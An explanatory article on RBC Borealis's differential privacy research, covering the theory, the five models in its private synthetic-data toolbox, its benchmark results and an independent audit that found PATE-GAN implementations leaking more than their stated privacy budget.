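# Borealis AI's research on differential privacy and private synthetic data

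## What Borealis AI released, and what differential privacy guarantees

RBC Borealis, formerly Borealis AI, is the artificial intelligence research institute of the Royal Bank of Canada (RBC), the country's largest bank. It builds models for the bank's products and publishes research. Some of that research is about privacy, and studies how an organisation can learn from records about people, or share something useful from them, without exposing anyone in them. The public work on privacy is small and consists mainly of a 2019 paper on reinforcement learning, an open-source toolbox for generating synthetic data (artificial records drawn from a model fitted to real ones), and some tutorials and interviews.

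Borealis AI's work in this area is based on differential privacy, a guarantee that adding, removing or changing one record barely alters the probabilities of a procedure's outputs. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006, and it has become the standard formal definition of privacy in data analysis. Because differential privacy is a property of the procedure, nobody can tell from a file of synthetic records alone whether it was produced with that guarantee.

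### The releases, 2019 to 2021

The earliest item, from January 2019, is *Privacy-preserving Q-Learning with Functional Noise in Continuous Spaces* by Wang and Hegde, who both worked at Borealis AI in Edmonton. They showed how to train a reinforcement learner (a program that learns from rewards) so that its finished value estimates reveal little about the rewards.

The toolbox followed at the end of that year. Its Ecosyste.ms index entry, *A toolbox for differentially private data generation*, lists 12 December 2019 as the date the institute created the repository, though the code may have become public later. Nine minutes after that, the institute created a companion repository for one of the toolbox's five models. As of April 2024, the last recorded change to the toolbox was from July 2023, but RBC Borealis still listed it among its open-source tools in September 2026.

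On 1 October 2020 the institute opened RESPECT AI, an online hub for material on responsible AI. The launch notice, Borealis AI's *New survey shows that businesses want to practice more ethical AI* (2020), lists five areas: robustness against attacks, data privacy, fairness, model governance and explainability. The privacy area held publications and the code for private synthetic data. A two-part tutorial on differential privacy came out around the same time. RBC Borealis credits part I, on the basic theory, to Marcus Brubaker and Simon Prince, and part II, on machine learning, to Sharma, Hegde, Prince and Brubaker. Part I was already out when Brubaker announced part II in a March 2021 post, *Differential Privacy Tutorial (Part 2)*.

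In its launch notice, Borealis AI described the code's intended users as AI developers and researchers, and offered it as-is, with no warranty and no liability for damages. It also said the code was "not designed for commercial use", which describes its purpose but doesn't by itself forbid commercial use. The companion repository carries the AGPL-3.0 licence, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Code for differentially private Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation model*. That licence permits commercial use, provided that anyone who runs a modified version as a network service offers its source code to the users. Ecosyste.ms lists the toolbox's own licence only as "other", so a company that wanted to build on the toolbox would need to read the terms.

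### Privacy protection in RBC's own models

ATOM (Asynchronous Temporal Model) is the obvious place to look for this research in use at the bank. It is a foundation model, a large model that can serve many tasks after one broad round of training, and RBC Borealis trained it on billions of client transactions. RBC formally announced it in the summer of 2025 (Thomas, 2025) but had used it since 2023. The announcement, published by FF News as *RBC’s Proprietary AI Foundation Model for Financial Services*, gives credit decisions and personalised offers in the Avion Rewards loyalty programme as example uses. By 2026 the model served 15 RBC products, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Estimates $1B in Revenue Lift by Embedding AI in Core Banking*.

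RBC said in the announcement that it had "securely trained" ATOM and that the data never leaves its control. On its page about the model, RBC Borealis' *ATOM*, the institute refers to a responsible AI framework "focused on privacy, fairness and transparency" but names no technique. These assurances concern where the data is stored and who can access it. Differential privacy addresses a separate risk, that a model's outputs reveal something about the records it was trained on. A bank could have excellent security without protecting against that risk.

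There is no public evidence that RBC has used differential privacy or the toolbox in any model it runs for clients. In *Advancing responsible AI adoption*, the main page of the RESPECT AI hub, RBC Borealis writes that it "focuses on differential privacy in our research" and offers the toolbox to researchers. Banks publish little about their internal controls, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that RBC hasn't used either one. Differential privacy is also less needed for a model that stays in-house than for a dataset given to outsiders, which is the use the toolbox is designed for.

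RBC Borealis' newer *Detecting mule account fraud with federated learning* describes a system for spotting accounts that criminals open to move stolen money. In federated learning, each bank trains a local model on its own data, and the banks learn jointly without handing over customer records. This also controls where records travel, but does not by itself quantify how much a trained model reveals about them.

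### Why deleting names and restricting queries fail

Part I of the tutorial begins with the protections that organisations tried first. The simplest is to remove names and addresses. An insurance group did this before releasing health records in Massachusetts, and in 1997 a graduate student identified the records of the state's governor, William Weld, by matching the data against public voter rolls. Brubaker and Prince call this a linkage attack. It works because the remaining fields, such as gender, postal code and age, are often unique in combination, even in a very large database.

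One fix is k-anonymity, which requires every record to look the same as at least k − 1 others. The data holder achieves this by deleting whole fields and censoring unusual entries. But records with more fields are less likely to match exactly, so the method works only for very large datasets with a few simple fields, which are very different from a client's transaction history.

Another approach is to withhold the data and answer only questions about large groups. Brubaker and Prince defeat this with a tracker attack, using Brubaker as the victim. The attacker asks how many patients smoke, then how many patients smoke and are not named Marcus Brubaker. Both groups are large, so both questions are allowed, but subtracting one answer from the other shows whether Brubaker smokes.

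Researchers have proved that if a system's answers carry any information, an attacker who can ask enough questions can reconstruct the dataset. This result is known as the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery. Perfect privacy therefore requires useless answers, but privacy loss can still be measured and capped.

### The definition

The main idea of differential privacy appears in an old survey technique called randomised response. Suppose a survey asks people whether they cheated on their taxes. Each respondent secretly flips a coin and tells the truth on tails; on heads, a second flip decides between "yes" and "no". Any single "yes" could therefore have come from the coin. The survey can still estimate how many people cheated, because about a quarter of all answers will be random yeses. If 40% of respondents say yes, the true rate is about (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5, or 30%. A cheat says yes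 with probability 3/4 and an honest taxpayer with probability 1/4, so one answer can change the odds that a person cheated by at most a factor of 3.

Differential privacy turns that factor into a definition. Take a randomised procedure M and two neighbouring inputs D and D′, here two databases that differ in one record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

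Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Either database can be D, so the inequality limits the ratio in both directions. ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. At ε = 0, the two output distributions are identical, so the output reveals nothing about the record. In the tax survey, ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. The inequality must hold for every possible pair of databases, however unusual, and it holds whatever the attacker already knows.

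ε is easy to misjudge because it is an exponent. The toolbox's documentation on GitHub labels ε = 8 low privacy, ε = 5 medium and ε = 2 high. For each setting, the middle column of the table gives the largest ratio the definition allows between the two probabilities. The last column gives the most confident an attacker could become after seeing the output, having started with a 50–50 guess about whether a certain person's record is in the data. This is e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε).

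| ε | Largest probability ratio | Attacker's confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 2 ("high privacy") | 7 | 88% |
| 5 ("medium privacy") | 148 | 99.3% |
| 8 ("low privacy") | 2,981 | 99.97% |

These are upper bounds, and a real attack may achieve much less. But at ε = 5 or 8 the definition alone rules out very little, so any reassurance has to come from tests of actual leakage. The toolbox's labels make sense as a ranking of its three settings, but not as an assessment of any one setting on its own.

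When ε is small, taking part adds little risk. The lecture notes in Columbia University's *Differential privacy* give the example of a company whose terms allow it to publish statistics at ε = 0.1. Agreeing to those terms raises a customer's existing risk of any particular harm by at most about 11%, so a 1% chance becomes roughly 1.1%. The notes also explain that differential privacy limits only what a person's own record adds. If a study finds that smoking goes with lung cancer, anyone who knows that a man smokes can infer that his risk is higher, whether or not he took part in the study.

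The choice of neighbouring inputs matters as much as ε. If two databases are neighbours when they differ in one transaction, the guarantee covers one transaction, and a client with hundreds of them gets far weaker protection than the stated ε. For this reason, the Columbia example specifies "user-level" privacy, which counts everything about one user as a single change. Wang and Hegde needed a different definition and treated two whole reward functions as neighbours.

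### Adding noise to a count

To make a numerical answer private, the data holder adds random noise. The amount depends on the answer's sensitivity, which is the most it can change between neighbouring inputs. A count has sensitivity 1 because adding or removing one person changes it by at most 1. A sum of incomes has unlimited sensitivity unless the data holder bounds it, for example by treating every income above a cap C as equal to C, which makes the sensitivity C.

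The Laplace mechanism draws its noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. A scale parameter b controls the spread, and the probability density at distance x from the centre is proportional to e^(−x/b). Changing one record moves the centre of the output distribution by at most the sensitivity Δ, so it changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b). Setting b = Δ/ε makes this bound e^ε, the limit required by the definition of differential privacy.

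For a count at ε = 0.1, the noise has scale b = 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10. The chance that Laplace noise exceeds a distance t in either direction is e^(−t/b). If the true count is 100, an error of more than 10% means noise greater than 10, which happens with probability e^(−1), or about 37%. If the true count is 1,000, the same relative error needs noise greater than 100, and the probability drops to e^(−10), about 1 in 22,000. The same amount of noise protects each person equally well in both cases, but it causes a larger relative error in the smaller count, which is why private statistics on rare conditions or small branches are hard to get right.

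Suppose an analyst asks the question five times. Each answer has fresh noise, so the analyst can average the answers to get closer to the truth, and each repetition weakens the privacy guarantee. Under the composition rule, the budgets add up. Five answers at ε = 0.1 use a total budget of 0.5, and the largest probability ratio rises from 1.11 to 1.65. To stay within 0.1 overall, a data holder has to give each answer a budget of 0.02, which means noise of scale 50. For a true count of 100, each answer is then wrong by more than 10% about 82% of the time.

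Composition also protects against the tracker attack. The two true smoking counts differ by 0 or 1, but at ε = 0.1 each, the noise in their difference has a standard deviation of 20. The attacker uses 0.2 of the privacy budget and learns almost nothing. The protection lasts only as long as someone tracks how much of the budget has been used and stops answering queries when it runs out.

The other basic property is post-processing, which means that further computation on a private output causes no extra privacy loss as long as it doesn't use the original data. Combining the output with voter rolls, film ratings or any other outside source can't weaken the guarantee, so the linkage attack that exposed Weld's records can reveal no more than ε already allows. The property also helps in designing private methods. Brubaker and Prince consider the average of a set of values capped at C. Its sensitivity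 is C, because in the worst case the database is empty and one new entry determines the average, and noise on that scale obscures the answer. If the data holder instead uses half the budget for a noisy sum and half for a noisy count, dividing the sum by the count uses no more of the budget. In their example, at ε = 0.01, the second method was around 400 times more accurate for the same total budget.

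### Gaussian noise and the meaning of delta

Machine learning mostly uses noise from the normal, or Gaussian, distribution. Its tails are thinner than Laplace tails, so extreme values are rarer, but far out in those tails the ratio between the two probabilities grows without limit and no finite ε can hold. The definition therefore gets some slack, written δ (delta):

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

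Wang and Hegde give the standard result that, for ε below 1, Gaussian noise with standard deviation √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) × Δ/ε is enough for (ε, δ)-differential privacy. For a single count, this is more noise than the Laplace mechanism adds. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard deviation is about 48, against 14 for Laplace. The Gaussian mechanism adds less noise when the output has many parts, because it measures sensitivity as straight-line distance (the ℓ2 norm), while the Laplace mechanism adds up the change in every part (the ℓ1 norm). If one person can shift 100 different counts by 1 each, the ℓ2 sensitivity is 10 and the ℓ1 sensitivity is 100. The noise on each count then has a standard deviation of about 480 with the Gaussian mechanism and about 1,400 with the Laplace mechanism. This difference matters for neural networks, whose training updates have thousands or millions of parts.

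Brubaker and Prince informally describe (ε, δ)-differential privacy as ε-differential privacy that holds with probability 1 − δ, and warn that the remaining cases can include large breaches. How small δ should be depends on the size of the dataset. For example, a procedure that published each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise withheld it, would satisfy the definition. With 100,000 records and δ = 10⁻⁵, the value used in the toolbox's experiments, it would expose one person on average.

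### What the guarantee means for synthetic data

Post-processing makes synthetic data attractive because a data holder can use the privacy budget once, to train a generative model, and then draw any number of artificial records from it for others to analyse freely. Answering questions one at a time would eventually exhaust the budget. The training itself must be private, however. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide to the subject, stresses that synthetic records are not safe merely because they are artificial, since a model can reproduce details of the people it learned from.

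In an explainer for general readers during the first months of COVID-19, RBC Borealis made a stronger claim, that noisy synthetic data "can be shared without compromising users’ privacy" while yielding the same aggregate insights as the raw data. The definition of differential privacy supports neither part of this claim. Differential privacy limits leakage to a level that someone chooses, and at ε = 8 the limit is very loose. The noise also reduces accuracy, and the explainer later concedes that the method is "not a free lunch", particularly for small datasets. The tutorial is more reliable because it states outright that absolute privacy is impossible.

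The difference matters in practice in the explainer's main example, where a network of hospitals pools synthetic patient records because each hospital has too few diabetes patients to train a good model. Composition applies across institutions as well as within them. If three of those hospitals treated the same patient and each released its data at ε = 2, that patient's total privacy budget would be 6, and the largest probability ratio would be about 403.

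## How the toolbox generates private synthetic data

The toolbox contains five generative models, which RBC Borealis describes as state of the art on its *open source* page. Researchers elsewhere invented four of them, and the fifth seems to be Borealis AI's own differentially private version of an existing method. All five use the whole privacy budget to fit a model to the real records, so generating artificial records from that model causes no further privacy loss.

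The models differ in where they add the noise. DP-WGAN and IMLE add it to the updates that train a neural network. PATE-GAN adds it to votes, and RON-Gauss and Private-PGM add it to summary statistics.

### DP-WGAN

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into artificial records, and the discriminator learns to tell those records from real ones. Training alternates between the two, and each update to the generator makes its records harder to detect. DP-WGAN uses a variant called the Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator gives each record a score instead of a probability of being real. *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) credits DP-WGAN to Moustafa Alzantot and Mani Srivastava, who published code for it in 2019.

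The privacy comes from DP-SGD, or differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave the method its standard form. They first considered adding noise only to the finished network. But nobody has a useful limit on how much one record can change the final weights, so the noise would have to cover the worst case and would ruin the model. DP-SGD instead limits each record's influence at every step of training:

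1. Take a random batch of records and compute a gradient for each one. The gradient shows how the error on that record changes with each of the network's weights.
2. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C. A longer gradient g becomes g × C/‖g‖, and a shorter one stays as it is.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Divide by the batch size and move the weights a small step in the opposite direction.
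5. Add the step's privacy cost to a running total.

Clipping ensures that adding or removing a record changes the sum of the gradients by at most C. Without it, one unusual record could produce a gradient too large for any fixed amount of noise to hide. A larger C distorts the gradients less but requires more noise.

Part II of the RBC Borealis tutorial describes a different version of step 3, which adds separate noise to each gradient before averaging. For a batch of 64, this leaves eight times as much noise in the average as the original method by Abadi and colleagues, so the original is the better one to implement.

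Only the discriminator trains on real records, so only it needs DP-SGD. The generator learns from the discriminator's output, so its training counts as post-processing. The privacy guarantee also holds against an attacker who can inspect the network's weights, so a data holder could release the generator itself.

### Counting the privacy cost

Training takes thousands of steps, and adding up the worst-case privacy loss of each one greatly overstates the total. Abadi and colleagues invented the moments accountant to bound the total more tightly. An output's privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under two neighbouring datasets. The noise makes this loss random, and it is usually well below its worst case.

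The accountant tracks the distribution of the loss. For each of several whole numbers k, it computes the logarithm of the average of e^(k × loss), a quantity called a log moment. It then takes the largest value over all neighbouring datasets. These values add up from step to step. If α(k) is the total after training, the final budget is

ε = the minimum over k of [α(k) + ln(1/δ)] ÷ k.

In one example, each step uses 1% of the data, σ is 4, δ is 10⁻⁵ and training lasts 10,000 steps. The best earlier general method gives ε ≈ 9.34, and the moments accountant gives 1.26. The largest probability ratio, leaving δ aside, falls from about 11,400 to 3.5. The trained network is the same in both cases, but the tighter bound lets a data holder train for longer within a given privacy budget.

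The privacy loss from a training step is also smaller when the step uses a smaller share of the data, which favours large datasets. For DP-WGAN at ε = 2, Borealis AI set σ to 7 on a diabetes dataset with 4,412 records, but to 1 on a loan dataset with 230,633. A batch of 64 records is about 1.5% of the first dataset and 0.03% of the second.

Borealis AI chose the noise level σ so that the privacy budget would last for about as many passes through the data as non-private training needs. Finding that number by first training without privacy on the same data leaks a little information that ε doesn't count. *Exploring Better Trade-off in Private Data Generation*, a project by TianqiCS built on the toolbox, instead fixes the noise and the length of training, then records the resulting ε.

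### Micro-batches and the cost of clipping

To save time, the toolbox splits each batch of 64 records into eight micro-batches of 8, averages the gradients within each, and clips these averages to a norm of at most C = 0.1 instead of clipping each record's gradient. The sum of the eight clipped averages has a norm of at most 0.8, while the sum of 64 separately clipped gradients could reach 6.4. The noise added to the sum is the same in both cases, so micro-batching can make it up to eight times larger relative to the signal.

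Micro-batches also affect the privacy calculation. Removing one record can reverse the direction of its micro-batch's clipped average, a change of up to 2C, whereas removing a separately clipped gradient changes the sum by at most C. If the privacy accounting still uses a limit of C, the reported ε will be too small.

Efficiency matters for the toolbox because DP-SGD has to limit each record's share of the gradient, whereas ordinary training software needs only the combined gradient of a batch. Zhiqi Bu, a researcher at Amazon, told RBC Borealis in an interview for RESPECT AI that an inefficient implementation can sometimes take 100 times more memory or training time, particularly for large models.

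Bu and colleagues reduce the time and memory this takes with DP-BiTFiT, which adapts an already trained model by changing only its bias terms, the constants that a network adds at each layer. These make up about 0.1% or less of the parameters in the models they tested. The gradient of a bias term doesn't directly involve the layer's input, so the software doesn't have to store that input for every record. Bu said the method is up to 30 times faster than private training of all the weights and uses up to 8 times less memory, with accuracy close to that of non-private training. The method is less relevant to the toolbox, which trains small networks from scratch.

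### PATE-GAN

James Jordon, Jinsung Yoon and Mihaela van der Schaar introduced PATE-GAN in 2019. They combined a GAN with PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues had published two years earlier.

PATE splits the private records into separate parts and trains one model, a teacher, on each part without noise. The teachers then vote on labels for a set of public records. PATE adds Laplace noise to the vote counts and gives each public record the label with the higher noisy count. It then trains a new model, the student, only on these labeled public records. Since each private record is used to train only one teacher, changing it can change at most one vote per public record.

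PATE needs public data, and a bank or hospital may have none that resembles its own. PATE-GAN uses the generator's output instead. According to Ganev and colleagues, the toolbox repeats the following cycle with batches of 64:

1. Each teacher gets five updates, in which it learns to tell its own part of the real data from generated records.
2. The student gets five updates. For each one, the teachers vote "real" or "fake" on new generated records, and the student learns from the noisy results.
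3. The generator gets one update, which makes its records look more real to the student.

The student acts as the discriminator, but it learns only from generated records. If the generator never produces realistic records, the student has no good examples to learn from.

The toolbox uses 10 teachers and sets the noise through a parameter called lap_scale, which is the inverse of the noise scale b. Ganev and colleagues support this reading, explaining that larger values mean less noise. They criticise another implementation for using the parameter itself as the noise scale, but report no such error in Borealis AI's code. At ε = 2, Borealis AI used a lap_scale of 10⁻⁴ on all four of its datasets with continuous columns, so the noise scale was 10,000.

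That is an enormous amount of noise for ten votes. Suppose all ten teachers vote "fake". With separate noise on each count, the chance that the noise reverses a lead of 10 is

½ × e^(−10/b) × (1 + 10/(2b)).

For b = 10,000 this is 49.975%, so a unanimous vote produces the right label only about 50.03% of the time.

Each of these weak labels uses very little of the privacy budget, and the method relies on collecting huge numbers of them. One changed vote lowers one count by 1 and raises the other by 1, so each label has a privacy loss of ε = 2/b, or 0.0002. Simply adding these losses would allow 10,000 labels at ε = 2. Under the moments accountant, each label adds at most 2k(k + 1)/b² to α(k), which allows about 4 million labels at the same ε with δ = 10⁻⁵. If the teachers were unanimous and correct on every one, the student could expect 2,001,000 correct labels. Coin flips would give 2,000,000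 on average, with a standard deviation of 1,000, so they would produce at least 2,001,000 correct labels about one time in six.

Simply reducing the noise doesn't help. At b = 10, a unanimous vote gives the right label 72% of the time, but each label adds 0.2 to the privacy loss, so the budget allows only ten labels.

More teachers would help, because one record still changes only one vote while the largest possible lead grows. With noise of scale 10,000, the unanimous choice of 1,000 teachers would still win about 52.5% of the time, which adds up to a strong signal over millions of labels. But each teacher needs enough records to learn from. The original PATE-GAN paper used one teacher per 1,000 records. At that ratio, the toolbox's credit dataset of 90,201 records would support about 90 teachers, and its diabetes dataset only 4.

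### IMLE

Implicit maximum likelihood estimation, or IMLE, trains a generator without a discriminator. The method comes from *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2018), which did not make it private. Training first generates a pool of m artificial records from random inputs. For each real record, it finds the nearest artificial one and adjusts the generator to bring the two closer together. If T is the generator, z₁ to z_m are the random inputs and y₁ to y_n are the real records, training minimises the average, over random draws of the inputs, of

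Σᵢ minⱼ distance(T(zⱼ), yᵢ).

A model that gives the real data high probability should produce many samples near each real record, so the nearest sample should be close.

A GAN can fail by producing convincing records of only a few kinds, a problem known as mode collapse. *Multimodal Image Synthesis with Conditional Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2020) explains that IMLE avoids this by requiring an artificial record near every real one. This could be useful for bank data, where the interesting cases, such as defaults, are often rare. But the same requirement makes some artificial records resemble those of unusual people, who have the most to lose from a leak.

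Here the real records directly affect the generator's training, so the generator itself must be trained with DP-SGD. This is practical because the method matches each real record to its nearest artificial record, so removing one person removes only one term from the sum. If it instead matched each artificial record to its nearest real one, one person's record could be matched to many artificial records, and hiding that person's influence would take much more noise.

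The private version is the part of the toolbox that Borealis AI seems to have developed itself. The code for this model is in the toolbox's companion repository, listed by Ecosyste.ms.

### RON-Gauss

The simplest of the five models comes from *RON-Gauss* (Chanyaswad, Liu and Mittal, 2017). It relies on the Diaconis–Freedman–Meckes effect, the mathematical result that, under suitable conditions, most projections of data with many columns onto a few dimensions look roughly like a normal distribution. A normal distribution is easy to fit privately because it requires only a mean and a covariance matrix, which describes how the columns vary together.

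For n records with m columns, the basic version works as follows:

1. Scale each record, treated as a vector, to length 1.
2. Compute the mean, add Laplace noise based on a sensitivity of 2√m/n, and subtract the noisy mean from every record. Scale the records to length 1 again.
3. Project them onto p randomly chosen perpendicular directions. The choice doesn't depend on the data, so it uses none of the privacy budget.
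4. Compute the p × p covariance matrix and add Laplace noise to it.
5. Draw artificial records from a normal distribution with that covariance.

The total ε is the budget for the mean plus the budget for the covariance. A version for prediction tasks leaves the label out of the projection, since mixing it with the other columns would make it unusable. Each projected column is a blend of all the original columns except the label, so an analyst can train a classifier on the projected data but can't read off anyone's age or income.

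The privacy proof understates the sensitivity of the covariance matrix. Chanyaswad and colleagues give it as 2√p/n, but the Laplace mechanism needs a limit on the total change across all p² entries, which can be larger. Suppose p is 16, and a projected record with every value equal to ¼ is replaced by one whose values alternate between ¼ and −¼. Half of the 256 entries then change by 1/(8n) each, for a total of 16/n. The paper's formula gives 8/n, so the covariance step adds half the noise it should and can use twice its stated privacy budget, as can any code that follows the formula.

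### Private-PGM

Private-PGM also uses noisy statistics, but these are counts. *A simple recipe for private synthetic data generation* (McKenna and Liu, 2022) describes it as a way to carry out the last step of a three-step method called select, measure, generate. The data holder first selects small sets of columns, such as marital status and sex, then counts how many people have each combination of values and adds noise to every count. These tables of counts, called marginals, suit differential privacy well because adding or removing one person changes only one cell in each table, by 1.

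The third step fits a probabilistic graphical model, which represents a distribution over all the columns by modeling the relationships among a few columns at a time. Many distributions could match the noisy counts equally well, so Private-PGM picks the one with the highest entropy, which adds no patterns beyond those in the counts. This step is post-processing because it doesn't use the real records.

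McKenna and Liu demonstrate the method on five marginals from US census data, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 50 to each count. The privacy loss is only about ε = 0.22 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The synthetic data was up to 30% closer to the true counts than the noisy counts were, because the fitting step removes contradictions between tables.

The error for unmeasured combinations depends on which marginals the data holder selected. In the same example, the error was about 0.02 for sex and income, but about 0.5 for education and occupation. The selected marginals linked both sex and income to marital status, so the model could infer much of the relationship between them. The marginals contained no comparable link between education and occupation. Measuring every pair of columns would fill such gaps but can make the graphical model too large to compute.

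The method also needs columns with a limited set of values, so a data holder has to sort amounts such as income into bands first. Borealis AI left Private-PGM out of its tests on datasets with continuous columns.

A graphical model of this kind was a key part of the winning entry in a 2018 competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, and related methods remain popular. The software library *dpmm* (2025) lists PrivBayes, MST and AIM as the three most widely used models based on marginals. They are weakest at capturing patterns that appear only when many columns are considered together. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4* argues that leading methods often overlook these patterns, and proposes an alternative that adapts a technique first developed for private images and text.

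## How useful and how private the synthetic data proved

Borealis AI tested whether the toolbox's synthetic records could replace real ones for training classifiers. It trained five kinds of classifier on data generated by each model and scored them on real records. The classifiers were logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest, naive Bayes and gradient boosting. The toolbox's documentation gives the results at ε = 8, 5 and 2, all with δ = 10⁻⁵.

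The score is the AUROC, which measures how well a classifier ranks cases. For loan data, it is the probability that a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen one who didn't. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy would be misleading because defaults are so rare that a classifier can be right more than nine times in ten by predicting that everyone will repay.

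### Results on two credit datasets

Two of the test datasets contain public credit data. Give Me Some Credit has 90,201 rows and 11 columns, and the task is to predict financial distress within two years. Home Credit has 230,633 rows and 403 columns, and the task is to predict whether a client will repay a loan. The table shows the average score of the five classifiers.

| Training data | Give Me Some Credit, ε = 8 / 5 / 2 | Home Credit, ε = 8 / 5 / 2 |
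|---|---|---|
| Real records (no privacy) | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| IMLE | 0.79 / 0.77 / 0.70 | 0.49 / 0.50 / 0.50 |
| PATE-GAN | 0.57 / 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.52 / 0.52 |
| RON-Gauss | 0.55 / 0.59 / 0.59 | 0.51 / 0.51 / 0.51 |
| DP-WGAN | 0.57 / 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.52 / 0.50 / 0.50 |

IMLE did well on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. Logistic regression scored 0.842 with real data, 0.787 with IMLE's data at ε = 8 and 0.770 at ε = 2. Even at ε = 2, the strictest setting, IMLE's data kept 79% of the real data's advantage over guessing. But the choice of classifier mattered a lot. Naive Bayes scored 0.502 with IMLE's data at ε = 2, against 0.837 with real data. An analyst who receives only synthetic records can't test these classifiers on real ones, and so can't tell which to trust.

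IMLE also needs enough data. On the much smaller diabetes dataset, its average fell from 0.72 at ε = 8 to 0.51 at ε = 2.

On Home Credit, logistic regression scored 0.754 with real data, but no combination of model, classifier and privacy level scored above 0.574 with synthetic data. The dataset's 403 columns are a more likely reason than a shortage of records, since it has more than twice as many rows as the other credit dataset. Borealis AI gave no scores for the same models trained without noise, so it's unclear whether the noise or the models caused the low scores. The scores were as poor at ε = 8 as at ε = 2, which suggests that a slightly looser privacy budget wouldn't have helped.

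Some scores rise as privacy tightens. With PATE-GAN's data for Give Me Some Credit, naive Bayes scored 0.471 at ε = 8, 0.737 at ε = 5 and 0.786 at ε = 2. On the diabetes data, DP-WGAN averaged 0.52, 0.68 and 0.51 at the same three levels. More noise shouldn't improve scores, so these swings probably come from chance or from the settings Borealis AI chose for each run. The documentation gives one score per combination and no margin of error, so small gaps between models mean little. IMLE's lead on Give Me Some Credit is harder to dismiss because it is large and appears at all three privacy levels.

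On both credit datasets, each of the five classifiers has the same RON-Gauss score at ε = 5 as at ε = 2, to three decimal places, even though the two settings require different amounts of noise. If the noise were too small to matter, the scores at ε = 8 should match as well, but they don't. Most likely, somebody ran one setting twice or copied one set of results into both rows.

The table omits Private-PGM, which Borealis AI didn't test on continuous columns. The documentation lists a separate, fully categorical version of a census dataset, but results on that version can't show how Private-PGM would have performed on the credit data.

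This benchmark measures only usefulness. Each ε in it is the limit on leakage that the code was meant to guarantee, and a coding error can make the actual leakage higher.

### How close PATE-GAN came to its published results

In a 2025 study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Ganev and colleagues examined the toolbox's version of PATE-GAN and five others. Members of the team that invented the method wrote three of the five. The Alan Turing Institute and the OpenDP project, which publishes the SmartNoise library, produced the other two.

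None of the six versions matched the original paper's results at ε = 1. On average across four datasets, the margin by which Borealis AI's version beat random guessing (an AUROC of 0.5) was 27.5% smaller than in the original paper. The other shortfalls ranged from 25% to 77%.

However, the original paper's results may not be a fair standard for comparison. The inventors' first code requires the user to supply the exact number of private records with each label. When Ganev and colleagues supplied those counts, that version's shortfall shrank from 24.6% to 3.3%. They consider using exact counts a privacy leak, because the counts get no noise and use none of the privacy budget. Much of the gap may therefore exist because code without this leak can't match the original results.

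The scores also overstate the typical performance of all six versions, because the auditors kept the best result from 25 synthetic datasets for each classifier. On a cervical cancer dataset, Borealis AI's version scored 0.943, slightly above the 0.940 from real data. That dataset has 858 patients, 55 of them with positive biopsies. A fifth of the records went into the test set, which therefore had about 11 positive cases, so few that luck can greatly affect the best of 25 results.

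The dataset closest to a bank's work contains 284,807 card transactions, of which 0.17% are fraudulent. Borealis AI's version averaged 0.630 on this dataset, compared with 0.874 in the original paper. Logistic regression reached 0.872 but a random forest only 0.508, so the data's usefulness again depended on the classifier.

The auditors also varied the number of teachers, the models whose noisy votes train PATE-GAN. On a dataset of 11,500 brain recordings, Borealis AI's version scored 0.617 with one teacher per 50 records, 0.673 with one per 1,000 and 0.636 with one per 5,000. With one teacher per 50 records, the extra votes didn't make up for each teacher having so little data.

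### Turning an attack into a measured ε

To test privacy, Ganev and colleagues ran a privacy audit, which turns the definition of differential privacy into a guessing game:

1. The auditor takes a dataset and makes a second version with one target record removed.
2. The auditor picks one version at random, trains the generator on it and gives the synthetic data to an attacker.
3. The attacker guesses whether the target was in the training data. This is a membership inference attack.
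4. After many rounds, the auditor counts the attacker's mistakes.

Let α be the rate of false alarms, where the attacker wrongly says the target was present, and β the rate of misses. The attacker's guess depends only on the generator's output, so the privacy guarantee limits it too:

1 − β ≤ e^ε × α + δ.

At ε = 1, an attacker with a 10% false alarm rate can detect the target at most about 27% of the time. If the attacker detects it 90% of the time, the true ε must be at least ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or about 2.2. The auditors also apply the inequality with the two error rates swapped, and keep the larger result. To account for chance, they replace both error rates with the upper ends of their 95% confidence intervals.

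The result, called the empirical ε, is a lower limit on leakage. A value well above the promised ε is strong evidence of a violation, but a low value may only mean the attack was weak. In this audit, even a flawless attacker would have produced an estimate of at most about 4.7, because a finite number of rounds can't rule out a small error rate.

The auditors trained 24,000 generators for two attacks on the six implementations, all with a promised ε of 1. The first attack used the cervical cancer data. To find a vulnerable target, they ran short trial attacks on the 64 patients whose records were furthest from the rest, and chose the easiest to detect. The attacker used the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of each column of the synthetic data. The second attack used an extreme case, a dataset of four identical records (0, 0, 0) with the target (1, 1, 1), and the attacker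 counted how often each possible record appeared in the synthetic data.

In both attacks, the attacker saw the synthetic data but not the trained model, as an outside recipient would. All six implementations leaked far more than ε = 1 allows, on the ordinary medical data as well as in the extreme case.

### Why a cautious accountant didn't prevent the leak

Only Borealis AI's version and SmartNoise's got an important part right by giving each teacher a separate share of the data. In one of the inventors' versions, an indexing error made every teacher train on the same share. In another, every teacher eventually trained on all the data.

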